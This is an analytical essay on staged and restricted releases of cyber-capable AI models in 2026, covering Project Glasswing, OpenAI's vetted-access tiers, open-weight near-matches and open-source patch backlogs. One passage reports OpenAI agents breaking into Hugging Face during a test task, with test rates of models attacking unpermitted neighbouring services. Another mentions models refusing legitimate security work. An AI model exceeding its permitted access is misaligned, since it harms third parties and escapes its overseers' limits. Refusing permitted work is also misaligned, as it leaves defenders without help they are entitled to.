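The earliest known leak of Mythos Preview happened on the day Anthropic announced it, when the small group described earlier gained access. Weights have leaked quickly too. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

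Copying a model by training on its answers is harder to date, because the copy appears as a new product with its own name. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how much the resulting models improved.

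In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House said that such copies only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" (quoted in Lebovic 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). Lebovic replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and gives the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as an example.

The argument continued with the next version, GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, researchers suggested that Z.ai might have copied it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's scores fit the memorandum fairly well. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming benchmark, against 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private one, which developers couldn't prepare for, the scores were 42% and 61%, and on ExploitBench they were 21% and 38%. But a developer that concentrated on well-known tests would produce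 the same pattern without copying, so the scores can't establish whether Z.ai copied the other models.

Restricting Mythos Preview should have made it much harder to copy, since few people could collect its answers. GLM-5.3 still came close to matching it. Z.ai may have achieved this through its own training, by copying models that were sold publicly, or both. In any of these cases, keeping one model's answers private delayed a near match by less than five months.

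Several of these channels involve resold accounts. In February, Anthropic described commercial services that resell access to Claude where the company doesn't offer it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Those accounts gave access to Anthropic's general models. A programme limited to a few hundred vetted organisations gives resellers far fewer accounts, though many people could still share a single login. Resale therefore seems a larger threat to the safeguards on public models, where a banned user can come back under another name.

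### Have restrictions driven people to substitutes?

Substitutes clearly exist, but displacement also requires that some users or developers turned to them because of the restriction. A security team that chose GLM-5.2 because it was cheaper would have chosen it without the restriction.

The best evidence about developers comes from Z.ai's statements. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. Z.ai argued that open-source programmers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, so the restriction gave it at least a selling point.

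Z.ai's release dates suggest that the restriction didn't make it work faster. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai released GLM-4.7 on 22 December 2025, GLM-5 on 11 February and GLM-5.1 on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The releases were 51 and 55 days apart before the restriction, and 70 and 59 days apart after it. All five models had open weights, so Z.ai didn't change its release policy either.

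The restriction may still have changed what Z.ai worked on. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for security tasks, and its ExploitBench score more than doubled from one version to the next. Mythos Preview had just shown that such a model was possible and that large companies wanted it. An open release would have shown the same, so the announcement may have mattered more than the limits on access. Moonshot, by contrast, says it reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

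There is even less evidence about users. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach in July. A defender therefore found an open-weight model useful in an emergency, but this alone isn't evidence of displacement, because Hugging Face's business is open models and it might have chosen one anyway. Price could also explain the choice, since Axios put the running cost of GLM-5.2 at half that of the leading American models.

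School closures were easier to study, because researchers could ask children about their contacts before and after schools closed. The equivalent for AI would be to record which models security workers use, and for what, before and after a hosted model starts refusing their requests. Without such data, we have no basis for quantifying displacement in AI, and we shouldn't reuse the shares from the epidemic examples.

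### Which channel set the delay

For Mythos Preview, the answer depends on what an attacker needed.

| Route | Time after 7 April 2026 | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised login | Same day | The model itself, for a small group, until Anthropic cut it off |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 16 days | Similar ability on many tasks, with safeguards |
| Anthropic's own public release | About two months | A model of the same class, with safeguards |
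| GLM-5.3 with open weights | About 143 days | Nearly the same exploit-building ability, without enforceable limits |

Most attackers who want to work unobserved appear to have to wait for an open-weight release. A login shared within one group doesn't help other attackers, and GPT-5.5 came with monitoring and refusals. GLM-5.3 was the first model in the table that any number of people could run beyond a developer's control. An attacker who could get around a hosted model's safeguards would have waited only until 23 April, but how many could do that is unknown.

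This ordering relies on leaks that became public. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights, or a criminal group that used a partner's login, would have good reason to keep it secret, and the developer might never find out. The 143 days are therefore closer to an upper limit for capable attackers than to an average. To halve these attackers' average wait, secret theft or access would have to succeed about four times a year, or after about three months on average if no open-weight model arrived first. That rate seems high for an ordinary criminal group but possible for a state agency that has already broken into a developer or one of its partners.

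Most people can't steal a model or buy a stolen login, so hidden leaks matter less for them. These people depend on what others publish or sell openly, and those dates are on record. The measured gaps are therefore most reliable for opportunistic attackers. Commey found that the number of such attackers matters more to the choice of policy than the speed of the most capable attackers.

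## What defenders did with the time in past staged releases

Defenders had about 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of an open-weight model that nearly matched it. The value of that time depends on what they changed during it. In Epstein and colleagues' influenza simulations, a travel restriction prevented cases in American cities only when people were vaccinated during the delay. The closest software equivalent of a vaccinated person is a computer with the patch installed.

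### The case for preparing

In 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology named this period the "adaptation buffer", meaning the time between a capability's first appearance in a few leading models and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. She argues that because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, a government that tried to keep it scarce for good would have to control ever smaller developers and ever more ordinary computers, which she considers unrealistic and authoritarian. She would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the buffer to build defences against it.

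Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had made a related case in 2024 for what they call societal adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. Adaptation in this sense limits how much damage each holder of the capability can do, assuming the number of holders stays the same. Their framework includes measures to avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a hacking model, these might be criminal penalties, patches and backups.

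AISI applies the same reasoning to the lag between closed and open-weight models, which it calls preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. But how prepared they are depends on how much they get done in that time. Suppose attackers will get a new tool in 20 weeks that lets them exploit 1,000 flaws. If defenders repair 30 flaws a week, 400 will be left, but if they repair only three a week, 940 will be left and the delay will do little more than postpone the attacks.

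### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a passage of text fluently. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. In the meantime it shared the larger versions with selected researchers, including groups at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

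Before the final release, readers in Cornell's survey gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. The Middlebury group showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

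Outsiders had already replicated GPT-2. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced the full model and would publish it, but he decided against publishing after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Later that month, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters, which they estimated cost about $50,000 to train.

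The Brown model came out about 75 days before OpenAI's, so anyone could download a model of that size for roughly the last quarter of the staged release. The nine months mainly produced knowledge about the model. There was no equivalent of a software patch, since nobody can fix readers' tendency to believe fluent text, and the detector was only a partial defence. The absence of visible harm is hard to interpret, because the staging may have helped or GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage on any release schedule.

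### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Fixing software flaws is easier than changing how people read, which gave Anthropic a stronger reason to stage the release of Mythos Preview. The programmer Simon Willison supported the decision on the day of the announcement, accepting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the industry needed time to prepare.

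The first 50 or so organisations in Project Glasswing found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported on 22 May that they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, the top two levels. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

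The 150 or so organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That month, Anthropic also made a model of the same class available to the public. The project's page says that Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its verification programme in October. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, says that this tier is for a few institutions that test the safeguards of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and that Anthropic vets new applicants with the US government. It also reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 129,000 flaws were found through Glasswing from April to July, 33,000 of them high-risk.

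The main lesson was that finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. People still had to check each flaw, report it, write a patch and get users to install it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and some volunteers who maintain open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In June, Anthropic said it would move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

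### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI relied more on checking who its users were. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed its checks, far more than the roughly 50 organisations then in Glasswing. OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and AISI to test its abilities and safeguards.

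The next version began as a limited preview on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August, many defenders were complaining about leading models refusing legitimate work. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber and split its access programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, while Daybreak Red also allows offensive work such as simulated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

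OpenAI released its general model GPT-6 Astra in September with exploit-building blocked, and said that trusted Daybreak users would get more of its abilities later (Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). The specialised GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, by default from approved networks, and that the rest of the tier would get it over the following weeks. Meanwhile, the previous version was opening to everyone in the tier, so most vetted users stay one version behind the first group.

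OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. The researchers also built working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the software at the core of many servers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, notes that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown and that the total was more than five times what researchers had managed with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The other 360 were already known, which shows that a flaw can still be exploitable after it is published.

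In an accident in July, OpenAI agents in a test environment broke into Hugging Face while working on an assigned task. Vetting users wouldn't have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI. In response to the break-in, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the new model as one that stays within the limits researchers set. Riley describes a test in which the model gets a difficult assignment and could easily break into neighbouring services it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%.

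Vetted users may get only modest extra capability. The security company Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If that is right, the restriction mostly concerns safeguards, and its strength depends on how well the public model's safeguards hold.

### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Anthropic publishes the best record of what happened after vulnerabilities were discovered, though only for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the first totals of vulnerabilities reported and patched, from 22 May. The dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), updated on 2 November, gives the later totals.

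| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. By November, outside experts had reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws.

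The number of fixes is disputed. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Infosecurity Magazine described a November review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The total of 5,083 is nearly the same as the dashboard's 5,087 reports, so the two sources differ mainly on how many reports led to a fix.

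The two counts already differed nearly five months into the project, when VulnCheck's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found 202 fixes in the ledger and the dashboard had 421. Garrity suspected that Anthropic compiled the ledger partly with AI and checked it too little. Some fixes may also be missing because Anthropic keeps a flaw's details out of the ledger until its disclosure period ends. Maintainers also repair some flaws without announcing it, so even the higher count may be too low. Whether the right figure is 4% or 12%, most of the reported flaws had no known patch seven months after the project began.

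Not all of the backlog is dangerous. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review and may include false alarms. Garrity compared the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings by then, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received five reports from Mythos Preview and confirmed one vulnerability. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed by November, but they judge whether a flaw is real, and a maintainer may still decide that it doesn't need fixing.

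Companies repaired their own software much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. They patched about 700 a week, 30 times the open-source rate. The flaws may have been easier, and the customers didn't have to work through an outside report. Still, the difference suggests that repair speed depends more on having paid staff with authority over the code than on having the strongest model. In Commey's terms, the deployment rate varies widely between defenders, so a single window length can't suit them all.

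### More flaws found, the same share exploited

Anthropic's reports are part of a much larger rise in recorded software vulnerabilities. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in mid-November that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities.

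The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady while the total number of flaws doubled. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of this year's flaws and fewer than 700 of last year's. If AI were mostly finding obscure flaws that no attacker would bother with, the share should have fallen. However, the figures include only the exploitation that somebody noticed, and attackers may yet use flaws recorded in the autumn. The figures also don't establish that attacks became more harmful, since one flaw in a common program can matter more than a hundred in rare ones.

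Finding a software flaw protects users only once the fix is installed on their machines. Until then, the report of the flaw could leak, and someone who may already have too much work has another job to do. Counting fixes also doesn't measure how many flaws remain. If a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws and its maintainers fix 100, an attacker who finds one of the original 1,000 at random still has a 90% chance of finding one that is unfixed.

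But attackers probably don't search at random. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws as the defenders, which makes each repair more useful than the simple arithmetic implies. There is some evidence of this overlap. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and describes several researchers reporting the same AI-discovered flaw. The overlap also makes the backlog more dangerous, because a similar open-weight model may also find a flaw that Claude found in May and nobody has repaired.

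### Fixes that attackers can read

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, as in Landolt and colleagues' model. Security researchers call the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines the patch gap. Attackers have long known about this gap, but exploiting it took time and expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives more detail on Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, which an open-weight model carried out.

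GLM-5.3 had only the information that was public when each of the six Firefox versions came out, between 17 September and 26 October. It built each attack within 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The cost of about $1,000 per version excludes preparation. With preparation included, the total spent on Firefox was more than $100,000. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about the same spending. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

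Both browsers now send out updates every week. If a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week and ships with the next update, there is a five-in-seven chance that it will have been public for more than two days by then, which is long enough for an attack like these. Users who install updates late are exposed for longer, and so should be users of software that is updated less often. Anthropic's count of 629 patched flaws includes flaws whose patches many users may not have installed.

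This complicates the idea of a defender-first window. Glasswing and Daybreak lead to more fixes, and people outside the programmes can use each published fix as a clue to the flaw without needing the restricted model. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster. That is harder for open-source projects, which usually do their work in public. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

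### Defenders without early access

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first recipients, and most were large organisations. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start but objects that companies able to pay for vetted access depend on open-source projects with no security budget. The maintainers of those projects face many automatically discovered flaws without the tools that found them. The same outcome is possible in Commey's model.

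Anthropic's main reply is that repairs reach more people than access does. When a browser maker fixes its browser, everyone who uses it benefits, including people outside Project Glasswing. This works well for widely used products with a strong company behind them, but a small organisation that runs unusual or home-made software gains little.

Developers can also share the model's findings with small projects without giving them the model. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and in October it began offering them free regular scans. It has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. But the maintainers who asked for slower reporting already had more findings than they could handle, so they may need someone to write and test patches more than they need another free scan. Glasswing's partners already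 use Mythos Preview to write patches, and access to the model could help these maintainers do the same, as long as someone has time to check the results.

Wider vetting partly answers the objection. OpenAI's plan for thousands of verified individuals included people a programme for large firms would miss, and in November it offered more individual researchers early use of Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue. Since October, Anthropic has let security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work. Verification still takes effort, and a volunteer who maintains software in the evenings may never apply. More users also create more chances for a leak, so developers can't remove the objection without giving up some of the delay.

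The evidence supports part of O'Shei's complaint. Open-source projects have been slower to repair their software than large companies, and that gap probably existed before anyone restricted a model. The effect of the restriction itself is harder to see. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone on the same day, including attackers, would hardly have made a maintainer with a backlog of unpatched reports safer, though it might have done so for a maintainer who had time to spare but no access.

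### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned whether the delay was needed. Early in the autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. He thought their release would have led to more security incidents by speeding up existing trends, but not to a sudden jump. His main evidence was how little had changed after the release of GLM-5.3.

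This became harder to maintain in October, when researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On 30 October, Lambert kept most of the argument but reconsidered the word "fine". He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought some warnings had gone too far, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands. He took reports of overworked security responders as a sign that the system was working.

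Lambert's evidence is limited because GLM-5.3 came out after nearly five months of repairs. Its quiet first month suggests that an open release in late August was survivable. It is weaker evidence that a release in April would have been, when Mozilla had not yet shipped its 271 fixes and most large companies had barely started. The inference is stronger for open-source software, because maintainers had patched only a few hundred of the reported flaws by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If attackers had been ready to use such flaws on a large scale, September should have looked worse.

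October's disclosures are also inconclusive. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, so a surge in disclosures can indicate danger or progress. Lambert notes that the Binance incident is weak evidence too, because cryptocurrency firms suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

### Three cases and no comparison group

Developers released each of these models only once, so any estimate of what staging achieved relies on a guess about what an immediate release would have done. Combining the three cases doesn't help much, because GPT-2 generated text while the other models can attack software. OpenAI's cyber programme also overlapped with Anthropic's, so those two cases are hardly independent.

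Counts of fixes are especially easy to misread. Mozilla's 271 repairs don't measure the restriction's effect, because under an immediate release Mozilla would have had the model too and would presumably have fixed many of the same flaws. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is evidence that the newer model helped Mozilla. The restriction helped by keeping most attackers from using Mythos Preview while the repairs were under way. Its benefit is the attacks this prevented, which don't appear on any dashboard.

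Comparing restricted models with unrestricted ones wouldn't solve the problem, because developers restrict the models they think are most dangerous. If more attacks followed a restricted release than an open one, the cause might be the restricted model's greater capability rather than the restriction. Other things also changed during the same months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, cheaper models improved, and the publicity led companies outside the programme to look for flaws with whatever tools they had.

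Developers could answer the narrower question of how much an early scan protects an open-source project. Anthropic can't scan every project at once, so some have to wait. If it chose the order at random among projects of similar importance, researchers could compare attacks on projects scanned early with attacks on those still waiting. Medical researchers use this approach when they can't treat everyone at the same time. The trial would have to be large enough, and it couldn't measure the effect of withholding the model from the public, because attackers would have the same access to the model in both groups.
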